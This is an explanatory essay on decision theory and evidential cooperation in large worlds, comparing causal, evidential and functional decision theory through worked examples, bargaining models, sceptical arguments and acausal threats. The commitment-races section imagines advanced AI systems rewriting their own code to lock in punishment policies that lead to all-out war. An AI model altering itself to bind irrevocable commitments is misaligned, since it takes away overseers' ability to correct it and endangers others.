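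Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap, and call a closely related question perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. To apply their formula, an agent must already have a map of what depends on her procedure's output. Pearl worked out how to infer a causal map from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. They reply that people manage without such a method. Mathematicians, for example, reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. This reply has some force, because an agent who hasn't finished deliberating doesn't know her own output either. But she also needs to know which other facts would change if her output did.

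Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a falsehood when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who does *a*, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which she imagines running some other procedure. But Newcomb's predictor has studied her actual procedure. To imagine the box being full, she must imagine that the predictor expects her actual procedure to behave like the substitute, which again requires her to suppose a falsehood about her actual procedure.

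They also argue that CDT has a similar problem, since a deterministic agent can physically do only one thing and must still imagine doing another. That seems a fair answer to the objection that an agent can't "control" a mathematical function. But the two theories still aren't on an equal footing because, as Schwarz notes, philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but have no good model for supposing that a procedure had a different output everywhere.

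### Agents who resemble us only loosely

Almost everyone would agree on how an agent's decision is logically linked to an exact twin's, but it is hard to know where to begin working out its link to the decision of a stranger in another galaxy.

Suppose the stranger uses the same decision theory as the altruist but has different values and evidence, so the theory receives a different input. The sum of 6288 and 1048 is 7336. If it were 7337, would 6289 + 1048 be 7338, or would it still be 7337? Arithmetic can't settle this, because the supposition already contradicts arithmetic. Schwarz raises the same question about decisions, asking whether we may hold FDT's output for one problem fixed when we suppose that its output for another were different. Cooperation between agents with different values depends on the answer.

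Real agents also approximate FDT in different ways. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers two agents whose algorithms are similar but not identical. If each intervenes only on the output of her own algorithm, as in the formula above, mutual cooperation is no longer guaranteed. In the alternative the post favours, each conditions on her algorithm's output, much as an evidentialist conditions on her act. The other algorithm's output can then shift as well, and the two cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this evidential version, but point out that nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it needs when the logical statement being conditioned on is false.

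MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, argues that FDT is deeply indeterminate. Loosely similar agents illustrate the problem. A human and an alien may both be "weighing costs and benefits" if we describe them broadly enough, but their brains may have nothing in common when described in detail. To apply FDT, the altruist needs to know which description to use, and no one has shown that there is a correct one.

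Under FDT, d and e measure how much the other agents' chances of cooperating change when the altruist supposes a different output for her procedure. In the running example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 strangers run a procedure that changes with hers and the other 900 don't. Then d is 0.1, as before, and cooperating is worth +249. If only agents who share her values are similar enough to count, d is 0 while e is still 0.5, and cooperating is worth 0 − 51 = −51. This is worse than the −1 she gets under CDT, because she now expects 50 like-minded agents to give up c and no strangers to help in return. The break-even value of d is 0.017, or 17 strangers in 1,000. These numbers are invented, as before, but the difference between +249 and −51 depends entirely on what counts as the same procedure, so anyone who applies the wager of MacAskill and colleagues to FDT needs to work out this sum first.

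### XOR Blackmail

The verdict of functional decision theory is unclear for distant strangers, but in XOR Blackmail it is clear and differs from the evidential verdict.

An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter arrives and explains all this.

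Under EDT, she pays. Given the letter, paying means there are certainly no termites, so she loses $1,000, while refusing means there certainly are, so she loses $1,000,000.

Under FDT, she asks what would happen if her procedure responded to such a letter with one output or the other. Her procedure doesn't affect whether she has termites, but it does affect the conditions under which she gets a letter. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of termites was 1% before the letter came.

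| Output on reading the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Refusing is better by $990, so she refuses. She also refuses under CDT, but for the simpler reason that paying can't change whether there are termites.

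Evidentialists have a standard defence against older cases of this kind. In the best-known case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and a naive evidentialist gives up smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. The defence is that she can already feel the craving, so she learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help with the letter, because she pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

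Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with David Lewis's charge that evidentialists irrationally "manage the news". They add that Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't show this, because FDT and another rival to EDT give the same verdict as EDT there. For acausal cooperation, this means that someone can accept that evidentialists go wrong in the termite case without concluding that they go wrong in the twin case.

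An evidentialist may also be able to refuse. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) starts from the fact that an agent whose predictor simulates her can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. This uncertainty makes her reasoning more updateless.

Suppose the blackmailer always runs one simulation of her reading the letter, and both versions of her care only about what happens to the original. Then at least one version reads the letter whether or not there are termites. If she thinks of herself as a random pick from the readers in whichever world is actual, reading the letter gives her no evidence about termites. Their probability stays at 1%, so her expected losses are the ones in the table, and she refuses.

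But she might instead give more weight to worlds that contain more readers. If she pays, there are two readers when the house is sound and one when it has termites. If she refuses, there is one reader when the house is sound and two when it has termites. The probability of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2.0% if she refuses, so she pays after all. Whether she refuses therefore depends on how she reasons about being one of several copies, and on the blackmailer using a simulation rather than a cruder method. The rule that lets her refuse also has a drawback. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that an evidentialist who uses a rule of this kind can take a series of bets that is certain to lose. The post replies that she can consistently wish to commit herself against such bets in advance.

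The table sets these verdicts side by side. The two dilemmas have the payoffs of the original twin case.

| Choice | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma against an exact twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Dilemma against a distant near-copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate (disputed, if the algorithms differ slightly) |
| Cooperation with loosely similar agents | Don't cooperate | Cooperate if the sum is positive (disputed, because nobody has measured the correlations) | Unclear (disputed, because nobody can say who counts) |
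| XOR Blackmail, once the letter arrives | Refuse | Pay (disputed, if she may be a simulation) | Refuse |

### Do followers of FDT do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that agents who follow it end up with more utility. MacAskill objects that FDT violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of what each act will bring her to choose the best one. For example, in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an agent who follows FDT takes only the box with $1 million and leaves the extra $1,000 in the other, even though she can see what both contain.

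Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this case has the same structure as Parfit's desert, where many people think the stranded agent should pay the driver, and that agents who would take both boxes hardly ever see a full one. Schwarz is unconvinced. He considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Agents who would refuse may face less blackmail, but she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of her options. Schwarz calls refusing "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

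He also doubts that followers of FDT do better overall, since someone might set out to punish them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the comparison should cover only fair problems, in which an agent's results depend on what she does and not on how she decides, but they don't have a precise definition of fairness. One of their examples is a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular follower of FDT. That follower always loses, even though the rules penalise only behaviour.

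In another of Schwarz's cases, this one without a punisher, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under FDT he has children and is miserable. A defender of FDT can say that he gets the better of the two outcomes his decision procedure could have given him. Schwarz would say that he already exists and has made himself miserable for nothing. As with the blackmailer, they disagree over whether to judge a choice from the agent's current situation or from a point before it arose.

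CDT has problems of its own. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *Journal of Philosophy*) defends FDT with new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT, including one in which the best act is causally dominated. In the story behind the title, Death has perfectly predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will meet him there. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering him, for $1, a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escape. Under CDT he turns it down because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so one of the two cities always seems to offer at least a 50% chance without the coin. This is a strong point against CDT, but an evidentialist would buy the coin too, so it doesn't favour FDT over EDT.

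Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of cooperation by changing what agents care about. If each twin cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, both stay silent under plain CDT. Likewise, if the altruist in the running example came to value what the strangers value, she would help them without any acausal reasoning. But she was asking whether cooperating serves the values she has now, and Schwarz's proposal doesn't answer that.

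## Who the correlated agents are and what they want

An altruist who hopes to advance her own values by helping distant strangers needs to know what those strangers want. She also needs to know how strongly her choice is correlated with theirs, compared with its correlation with the choices of agents who already share her values.

Supporters of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) think an agent can make reasonable guesses about which agents are correlated with her and what they want. Sceptics think these agents mostly want what she already wants, or want things she cannot predict.

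### A compromise among value systems

Suppose the correlated agents hold many different values and each has some resources. They could all pursue one compromise goal, a weighted sum of everything they value. Each agent would then produce some of what the others value, and would produce more of whatever takes fewer resources where she lives.

Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows why the correlated agents should all use the same weights. Suppose Alice can give up 1 unit of what she values to produce 3 units of what Bob values, while Bob can give up 1 unit of what he values to produce 1 unit of what Alice values. If Alice gives up 1 unit and Bob gives up 2, each ends up 1 unit better off. Both can keep gaining in this way as long as they trade off their values at different rates, and in general the rates match only if both maximise the same weighted sum of their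 values.

The weights are harder to choose. Oesterheld suggested rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, so that one agent's values don't dominate merely because of the units. Treutlein gives a two-player example in which, under this rule, one player gives up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. The first player gets nothing back, so she would do better to stay out of the compromise.

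He therefore turns to bargaining theory, which starts from what each player would get if they failed to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over that starting point. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gains 1 for every unit either of them spends on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns to each agent's spending, so an agent must spend x²/2 units to produce x for him. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's values and Bob spends 3.15 on hers. Alice then gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8.

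The Nash solution leaves nobody worse off than before, and it doesn't depend on the units in which anyone measures utility. It also gives more weight to values that more players hold. Suppose two players share values, a third has different ones, and together they can create one extra unit of value to divide between the two sets of values. The Nash solution gives two-thirds of it to the shared values. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead splits the unit equally, which Treutlein thinks is wrong.

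Distant agents never bargain with each other. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option people converge on without communicating because it stands out. If the altruist looks for a simple rule with plausible axioms behind it and finds this one, perhaps agents who think like her will find it too. He admits that this is a judgement about psychology and that he has no game-theoretic proof of it. Convergence seems fairly plausible for agents who have studied bargaining, but even human economists, who share a literature, haven't settled on a single solution.

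### When gains from trade survive uncertainty

Treutlein's full model has many players, each in a separate part of the universe. Each player has a type, which consists of her values and circumstances. She knows her own type and has beliefs about how likely any other player is to be of each type. The model assumes that a player's utility is a sum of contributions from separate places, which leaves out, for example, people who care about average well-being across the universe.

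With many players, what a player produces for herself hardly matters next to what all the others produce. A compromise therefore benefits players of type t if

Σ p(t′ | t) × G(t′) > p(t | t) × L, summing over all other types t′

Here p(t′ | t) is the probability a player of type t assigns to a given other player being of type t′. G(t′) is what she gains from each player of type t′ who joins the compromise, and L is what she loses from each player of her own type who joins. If she is certain that everyone else is of her own type, she cannot gain from trade.

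This is much the same comparison as in the running example, where N·d·b is the gain from strangers and c·M·e is the loss from like-minded agents. Treutlein also considers players who may not be similar enough to cooperate, and argues that the same probabilities can include this uncertainty. Agents who exist but are unlikely to be correlated with her are then treated like agents who are unlikely to exist.

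How quickly the gains disappear depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein considers two types with equal resources, each of which can invest in its own values or the other's. If utility grows with the square root of what is spent in each place, the symmetric version of the model gives these results:

| Probability that another player has the other type's values | Share of resources each type spends on the other's values | Gain from trade |
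|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When the probability is low, halving it cuts the gain to roughly a quarter, because each type expects fewer partners and each partner has less reason to be generous. Treutlein credits this "double decrease" to Stuart Armstrong. With logarithmic returns, as in Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia" model, the gains shrink more slowly, because even a small contribution to neglected values is worth a lot.

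In these models, weak correlation favours a small compromise over none. The running example leaves out this possibility because it treats cooperation as a single act that requires a fixed sacrifice. An altruist who can choose how much to give could respond to weak correlation by giving only where a small sacrifice does others a lot of good.

Treutlein also asks whether cooperation is consistent with everyone's beliefs, using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their choices are correlated, and each player's act is the best one given what it implies about the others' choices. If the twins in the earlier dilemma expect their choices to match, each expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate, consistent with their beliefs.

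Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves some players better off, and none worse off, than an equilibrium in which they choose independently. The Nash solution qualifies if its starting point is such an equilibrium, but nearly any mutually beneficial deal also qualifies. The result therefore gives the altruist no reason to prefer one deal to another or to believe that the correlations exist. If the players think their choices are independent, the only equilibria in this model are those in which everyone serves their own values.

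A compromise among all the players may also be unstable, because some of them might do better by cooperating only with one another. Treutlein shows that this can happen with the Nash solution. In his model, a stable compromise always exists if a group that leaves expects the others to respond with whichever of their own efficient strategies is worst for the group. If the others go back to serving their own values, there may be no stable compromise. So even if the altruist knew what all the correlated agents wanted, she might not know which of them would end up in her compromise.

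### Rough rules for cooperating

No human could calculate the ideal compromise. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL), Lukas Gloor instead proposes cooperation heuristics, which are simple rules that roughly approximate the compromise. His first example is to help other value systems considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for small gains. He notes that this is good advice even for people who don't accept ECL.

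He also sketches a more ambitious procedure. The altruist considers only value systems that she can observe on Earth and weights them by the number and influence of their supporters who take ECL seriously. She then adjusts for historical accidents that made some values unusually popular here, perhaps using surveys of people's moral intuitions. She looks for projects that many value systems favour and works mainly on whatever she can do better than other people on Earth. She might also set aside an hour each month to pick a value system at random and think of a way to help it that takes few resources.

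Gloor thinks leaving out unfamiliar alien values does little harm. Adding a value system to the compromise brings in more helpers but also takes up some of everyone's attention. The gains come from shared priorities and from people doing what they are best placed to do. The altruist is best placed to help people whose values she understands, and aliens can help those whose values they know.

Gloor worries mainly about "superrationalizing", his term for following a different rule from the one you think you are following. Suppose the altruist's values are popular. She supports popular projects, tells herself that cooperation requires this, and expects everyone else to do the same. But the rule appeals to her partly because it suits her, and agents with unusual values don't have that reason to adopt it. Her choice may then be evidence only about other people with popular values.

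Someone with unusual values can make the opposite mistake of putting all her effort into popular projects, trusting that somebody better placed will look after the values most people neglect. But if even she never looks for chances to help those values, she has little reason to think that other agents do.

For this reason, Gloor tentatively considers it safer to work on priorities that the altruist shares with others than on projects that benefit only them. If the correlation does not exist, she has still done something for her own values. He calls the proposal highly speculative and thinks it reasonable to ask whether humans could get enough of the details right to gain anything.

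### Whose values should count for more

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden works out which values an altruist should care more about if ECL is correct. He considers people with what he calls universe-wide values. If they could have enough influence in places they can't physically reach, that influence would matter more to them than anything they do nearby.

He imagines two factions competing for influence. A supporter of faction A can spend her money on the contest or on something both factions want, such as preventing a disaster. If she chooses the shared project, her faction loses a little influence on her planet. But a supporter of faction B on some distant planet is probably facing the same decision, and her choice is evidence that he also chooses the shared project. If he does, faction A gains a little influence there, and both planets get more of what both factions want.

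Finnveden thinks the clearest practical case involves two groups of people who want to improve the very long-run future. Some aim mainly to fill it with good things, while others aim mainly to prevent suffering. Members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, which strengthens the case that their decisions are correlated. He suggests that they help one another when they give up little by doing so, avoid seriously damaging the other side's values, and divide work more by skill than by moral outlook.

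How much weight this deserves depends on the ratio of d to e. Finnveden argues that the case for ECL is almost the same whatever an agent's values are, so her response to it might be equally good evidence about everyone. But he also argues that she already has other evidence about how people in general respond to such arguments, so her own choice may tell her something new mainly about agents who are especially like her, who may well share her values. He is quite uncertain, but guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. That would mean caring at least 10% as much about their values as about his own.

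He is more cautious about aliens, and would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give the values of random aliens more than half the weight we give our own. If humans went extinct, aliens might settle some of the space we left behind, which could make preventing extinction less valuable. He thinks this effect is minor and unlikely to halve the value of preventing extinction from causes other than AI. He emphasises that it may be worth influencing how future AI systems treat alien civilisations. He estimates that ECL makes this 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, although the estimate relies partly on his intuition that we would care somewhat about aliens even without ECL.

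ECL might also favour values that are common across the universe over ones that are peculiar to us. In Finnveden's illustration, ten times as many agents share someone's view of suffering as share her view of a good future, but they are half as correlated with her on average, so work to reduce suffering becomes five times as valuable. An altruist who knew only how common a value was could badly misjudge this, because a fiftyfold drop in correlation would outweigh a tenfold advantage in numbers.

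He is least confident about misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended. They may be common in the universe, but their minds are probably less like ours than evolved aliens' minds are, so our decisions are less likely to be evidence about theirs.

### The case for carrying on as before

Jim Buhler accepts that ECL is right in theory but argues that it gives people no good reason to change what they do. He wrote the argument in June 2023 and posted it later, noting that it may not reflect his current views.

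Buhler thinks ECL matters in practice only if some agents correlated with the altruist have values that differ from hers. She must also be able to find out what those values are and how common each one is, and work out which actions would serve them. He concentrates on the problem of finding out what these agents value.

Buhler argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in sufficiently similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. An alien who independently discovered EDT meets only the first condition. Buhler considers the other two extremely demanding because human reasoning is so unstable. A person may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so Buhler doubts that even her own decisions on different days would always be linked.

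He then argues that the agents who do meet all three conditions are unlikely to be representative of everyone who practises ECL. Animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, although unrelated species occasionally evolve the same traits. Similarly, agents who reason alike in such detail probably have similar origins, and similar origins tend to produce similar values. A few agents might arrive at the same reasoning by a very different route, but the altruist would have no good way to predict what they want. Simulating them accurately would take enormous resources, and a crude simulation would probably mislead her.

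Buhler concludes that an agent should start from a "no-big-deal prior", the assumption that the best way to take part in ECL is to do what she would have done anyway. Until someone produces solid evidence against that assumption, he expects that attempts to help distant agents will waste resources more often than they succeed.

The other main statement of this view is DiGiovanni's essay, which Buhler considers better than his own. In it, DiGiovanni argues that ECL may not be able to guide humans or early AI systems, and probably not advanced superintelligences either. DiGiovanni also sketches the model of decision-making behind the claim that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values. In a later note, DiGiovanni wrote that the argument "basically holds up", but considered other topics more important.

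The sceptics' case depends much more on this difference in correlation than on Buhler's point about fragility. If moods and accidents make all decisions noisier, they weaken the altruist's link to like-minded agents as well as to strangers. If they multiply both d and e in the running example by a fraction f, the value of cooperating becomes 250f − 1, which is positive as long as f is above 0.4%. This value can be strongly negative only if the noise weakens d much more than e.

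Buhler's argument from common origins gives a reason to expect that. It seems strong for aliens, whose entire history differs from ours, but weaker for Finnveden's two groups of altruists, who may share an education, a decision theory and many sources and still disagree about how much suffering matters. Distant counterparts of people like these could resemble the altruist in the ways that matter for correlation without sharing her values.

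### What weak correlation does to the sum

If only d changes in the running example, and the other invented numbers stay as they were, the results are as follows.

| Value of d | Calculation | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, the original assumption | 300 − 51 | +249 |
| 0.05, which is 10% of e | 150 − 51 | +99 |
| 0.017 | 51 − 51 | 0 |
| 0.001, a sceptical assumption | 3 − 51 | −48 |

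The second row applies Finnveden's lower guess about people with different values. The last row shows the case Buhler and DiGiovanni think more likely, in which the altruist can expect 50 like-minded agents to stop helping her values and only one stranger to start. The result is much worse than the −1 she gets under CDT.

Cooperating can still be right for her when the sceptics are probably right. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that d is 0.001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.1. Cooperating probably does harm, but its expected value is 0.2 × 249 − 0.8 × 48, or about +11. With these payoffs, she should cooperate if she gives the favourable case a probability above about 16%. Buhler claims that she is more likely to lose than to gain, but to establish that she should refuse, he would also have to show that the possible gains are too small to compensate.

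She could also be more selective about when she cooperates. If d is 0.001, cooperating has a positive value only when b is more than 51 times c. Helping others only when they gain at least a hundred times what she loses would still be worthwhile, provided the correlated agents follow the same policy. Weak correlation therefore weakens the case for Gloor's simplest rule much less than the case for a full compromise.

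Not knowing what others want is a separate problem, because it reduces b. If d is 0.1 but only one in ten attempts to help succeeds and the rest have no effect, b falls from 3 to 0.3 and the sum is 30 − 51 = −21. The altruist would need about one attempt in six to succeed to break even, and more if some attempts did harm.

### Committing to help in general

Nguyen and Aldred defend ECL against the objection that agents in different situations can't be sufficiently alike. They suggest that the altruist should be deciding whether to commit, from now on, to doing her best for the combined values of the agents who cooperate through ECL. They think that this option is simple and natural enough for many agents to notice, that agents can make such a commitment, and that agents deciding whether to make it are in roughly similar positions.

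Supporters and sceptics disagree largely about whether this is right. If the relevant choice is how to spend a particular amount of money on a particular day, few strangers face anything comparable. If it is whether to make a general commitment, a human and an alien might face almost the same question even though they want different things and have different resources. Their values would then affect the correlation much less. If d rose to e's value of 0.5, the sum in the running example would be 1,500 − 51 = +1,449.

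A commenter replied that intending to do something isn't the same as making your future self do it. Suppose the altruist makes the commitment and later can do something much better for other agents' values than for her own. By then she knows all the details of her situation, so her decision is evidence about agents whose situations are similar in detail, and it may no longer be much evidence about who made the original commitment. She could try to bind herself in cruder ways, such as joining communities with different values. But she might be unable to undo the change if she later rejected the argument for it, and the more specific her plan became, the fewer agents would face the same choice.

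Treutlein avoids this difficulty in his model by assuming that agents either can commit themselves or never learn enough to want to change the compromise. That seems a reasonable simplification for a mathematical model, but it is doubtful as a description of people, who break much simpler promises to themselves. An agent that could reliably commit itself would have more reason to expect the benefits Nguyen and Aldred describe.

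Even a binding commitment does not settle the details. Two agents might both promise to serve everyone's combined values but use different weights, and Treutlein's result about weights implies that they would generally miss some of the gains. They would also have to find out what the other cooperators value, which Buhler considers hopeless. Nguyen and Aldred recommend leaving most of this to the future and concentrating for now on actions that would benefit a wide range of agents while sacrificing little of what we value. Such a commitment is easier to keep, but it requires much less and so probably produces smaller gains.

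### Correlation depends on who is judging it

Soto argues that evidential correlations are subjective, whereas the argument so far has treated d and e as quantities that the altruist might estimate well or badly. Suppose Alice studies two algorithms, her own and Bob's. She can't tell what either will output, but they look similar to her, so she becomes more confident that they will output the same thing. How much more confident she should become depends on what she already believed about which similarities matter. Bob could study the same two algorithms with different background beliefs and see no useful connection between them.

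If that happens, Alice may cooperate because she takes her choice as evidence about Bob's, while Bob defects because he doesn't see the link. They can both read the code correctly and still disagree about how to reason from incomplete knowledge of mathematics, since there is no agreed method for doing that.

Buhler assumes for simplicity that whether two decisions are linked is a matter of objective fact, though he expects his conclusion to hold either way. A further complication, which Treutlein describes, is that the altruist and a similar agent are each trying to work out what the other would do. She can't settle her beliefs about its choice before making her own, because forming those beliefs already involves deciding how she will respond.

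Some of these subjective estimates can still be better than others. A person's probability of rain is also subjective, and she can improve it by looking at the sky. But two careful altruists could examine the same evidence and estimate d on opposite sides of 0.017, and neither could settle the disagreement by observing what the distant agents did.

### Evidence that could bear on d and e

Experiments on Earth could at least show how stable people's decisions are. In the *Self similarity experiment*, a player of the board game Othello compared their moves from 2020 with those from 2015. In 57% of positions the moves were the same, and in 76% the 2015 move was among those that seemed plausible in 2020. This seems to support Buhler's view that even a person and her earlier self can easily choose differently.

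The 57% isn't an estimate of e, however, because two strong players will often choose the same move when it is obviously best, and then neither choice is much evidence about the other. To estimate e, an experimenter would have to measure how much better someone could predict a similar person's choice after learning her own, given everything she already knew. The most useful decisions to study would be difficult ones on which well-informed people disagree.

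A more direct test would be to present the case for ECL to people with a wide range of moral views. If those who accepted it mostly had similar values, even after controlling for education and background, that would support DiGiovanni's claim that d is much smaller than e. If acceptance depended mainly on how people reason about Newcomb's problem and little on their moral views, that would support the argument that the case for ECL is much the same whatever a person's values. An intermediate result could still be useful, because the running example breaks even when d is only about 3.4% of e.

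Surveys of moral intuitions could help estimate other parts of the sum by giving some idea of which values are common and how much people would gain from different kinds of help, though they can't measure correlation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of ECL research lists a 2018 essay by David Althaus that discusses the importance of such work for cooperating with distant agents. How useful the surveys are for estimating aliens' values would depend on whether human intuitions reflect pressures that most evolved species face or accidents of our history.

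Evidence about minds with a separate origin would be harder to find. If such minds repeatedly arrived at the same decision theories as humans while keeping very different values, that would count against Buhler's argument from common origins. AI systems may be the nearest available test, but many of them learn from human writing, which could explain any agreement between their reasoning and ours. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the work on ECL took place, says that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

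## Threats and premature commitments

So far, every stranger in the running example has either helped the altruist or ignored her. But if she changes her behaviour because of what she predicts distant agents will do, some of them may be able to exploit this by threatening her.

Suppose a distant agent who cares only about art works out that the altruist wants to reduce suffering everywhere, including where the agent lives. It could resolve to create suffering unless she makes art. It can't tell her about the threat, but she might infer it by thinking hard about what such agents would do. For the threat to work, the agent has to predict whether she would give in, and she has to work out what it wants and whether it would follow through. A follower of CDT is a poor target because nothing she does can physically affect what the agent does.

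### When knowledge costs you

In a game of Chicken, Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight) or swerve. The payoffs below, with Alice's listed first, come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Alice swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

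Suppose Bob throws out his steering wheel and Alice sees him do it. She can now get 1 by swerving or −9 by daring, so she swerves and Bob gets 5. If she had been wearing a blindfold, throwing out the wheel wouldn't have influenced her. If Bob had known about the blindfold and expected her to dare, he would have swerved, and she would have got 5, which is 4 more than she gets when she can see him.

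Alice could also throw out her own wheel first. Let p be the probability that Bob has already thrown out his. If he hasn't, he will see what she has done and swerve. If she waits instead, she will swerve if he has bound himself, and both will swerve if he has waited too. Then

V(bind) = 5(1 − p) − 9p = 5 − 14p

V(wait) = 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p

Binding herself has a higher expected payoff for a driver than waiting if she thinks the probability p that the other driver has already done so is below 1/6. If both drivers put p at 10%, each expects 3.6 from binding and 2.8 from waiting, so both throw out their steering wheels and get −9.

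### Commitment races

A commitment race is a contest in which each agent gains by binding itself before the other does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that "consequentialists" are prone to such races. He uses the term for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone else's bad behaviour created their options. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

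An agent loses one of these races if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, whichever commitment came first in time. Agents who never meet can still learn about each other by thinking, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought for very long, even though more thought would lead to a better commitment. Kokotajlo considers updatelessness an important example because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

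He worries most about incompatible commitments. In his example, two advanced AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One decides that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. The two rules can differ a lot. If each side in Treutlein's three-player case insisted on the rule that favours it, one would demand two-thirds of the gains and the other half, for a total of seven-sixths.

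One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each would still have a reason to commit early, when it knows less. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. He answers that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and might have less reason to care about its reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes could be very high, especially if acausal trade is real.

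### Adding threats to the running example

The running example needs another term. Suppose that K = 1,000 agents each become 0.05 more likely to threaten the altruist if she reasons acausally, and that each threat costs her values 6 on average, whether she gives in or the agent carries it out. These numbers are as invented as the others. The sum becomes

1,000 × 0.1 × 3 − 1 × (1 + 100 × 0.5) − 1,000 × 0.05 × 6 = 300 − 51 − 300 = −51

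The threats reduce the altruist's original +249 by 300, to −51. That 300 equals her gain from strangers, so the remaining −51 is what her values lose when she and like-minded agents cooperate. Under CDT she would get −1. If the other numbers stay the same, acausal reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that each of the 1,000 agents threatens her by less than about 4.2 percentage points.

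K may be much smaller than N, because only an agent with a fairly good model of the altruist can threaten her. But such an agent can choose the threat she would mind most, so she might lose far more than 6 from each threat.

### Refusing to give in

If an agent is known never to give in, threatening her is usually pointless. FDT refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail for this reason, and Derek Parfit discussed a similar policy in 1984. He imagined a man on a desert island who has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The man enslaves the only other inhabitant, who frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. One day the man forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one. A follower of FDT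 would say the refusal was rational too.

In the running example, suppose that a policy of refusing reduces the extra probability of a threat from 0.05 to 0.005 but raises the average loss per threat to 20, because the agents who still make threats carry them out. The expected loss from threats is then 1,000 × 0.005 × 20 = 100, and the sum is +149. But if many agents committed themselves without considering her policy, the probability might fall only to 0.02. The expected loss would then be 400 and the sum would be −151, which is worse than if she had no such policy.

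To refuse threats, the altruist also has to recognise them. Parfit called a statement of the form "I'll do X unless you do Y" a warning if doing X would be worse only for the listener, and a threat if it would be worse for the speaker too. This helps with the bomb, but threats are harder to separate from offers. Suppose a distant agent will relieve the suffering of some animals only if the altruist makes art. This is an offer of trade if the agent would otherwise have left the animals alone, but it looks much more like a threat if the agent would otherwise have helped them and is holding back only to put pressure on her. To tell which it is, she needs to know what the agent would have done if it had never thought about her, which she can't observe. If she refuses too readily, she will turn down good trades.

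Yudkowsky suggests a softer policy for bargaining. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and so gains nothing by demanding more than $5. Two people whose ideas of fairness differ a little will still usually reach a deal.

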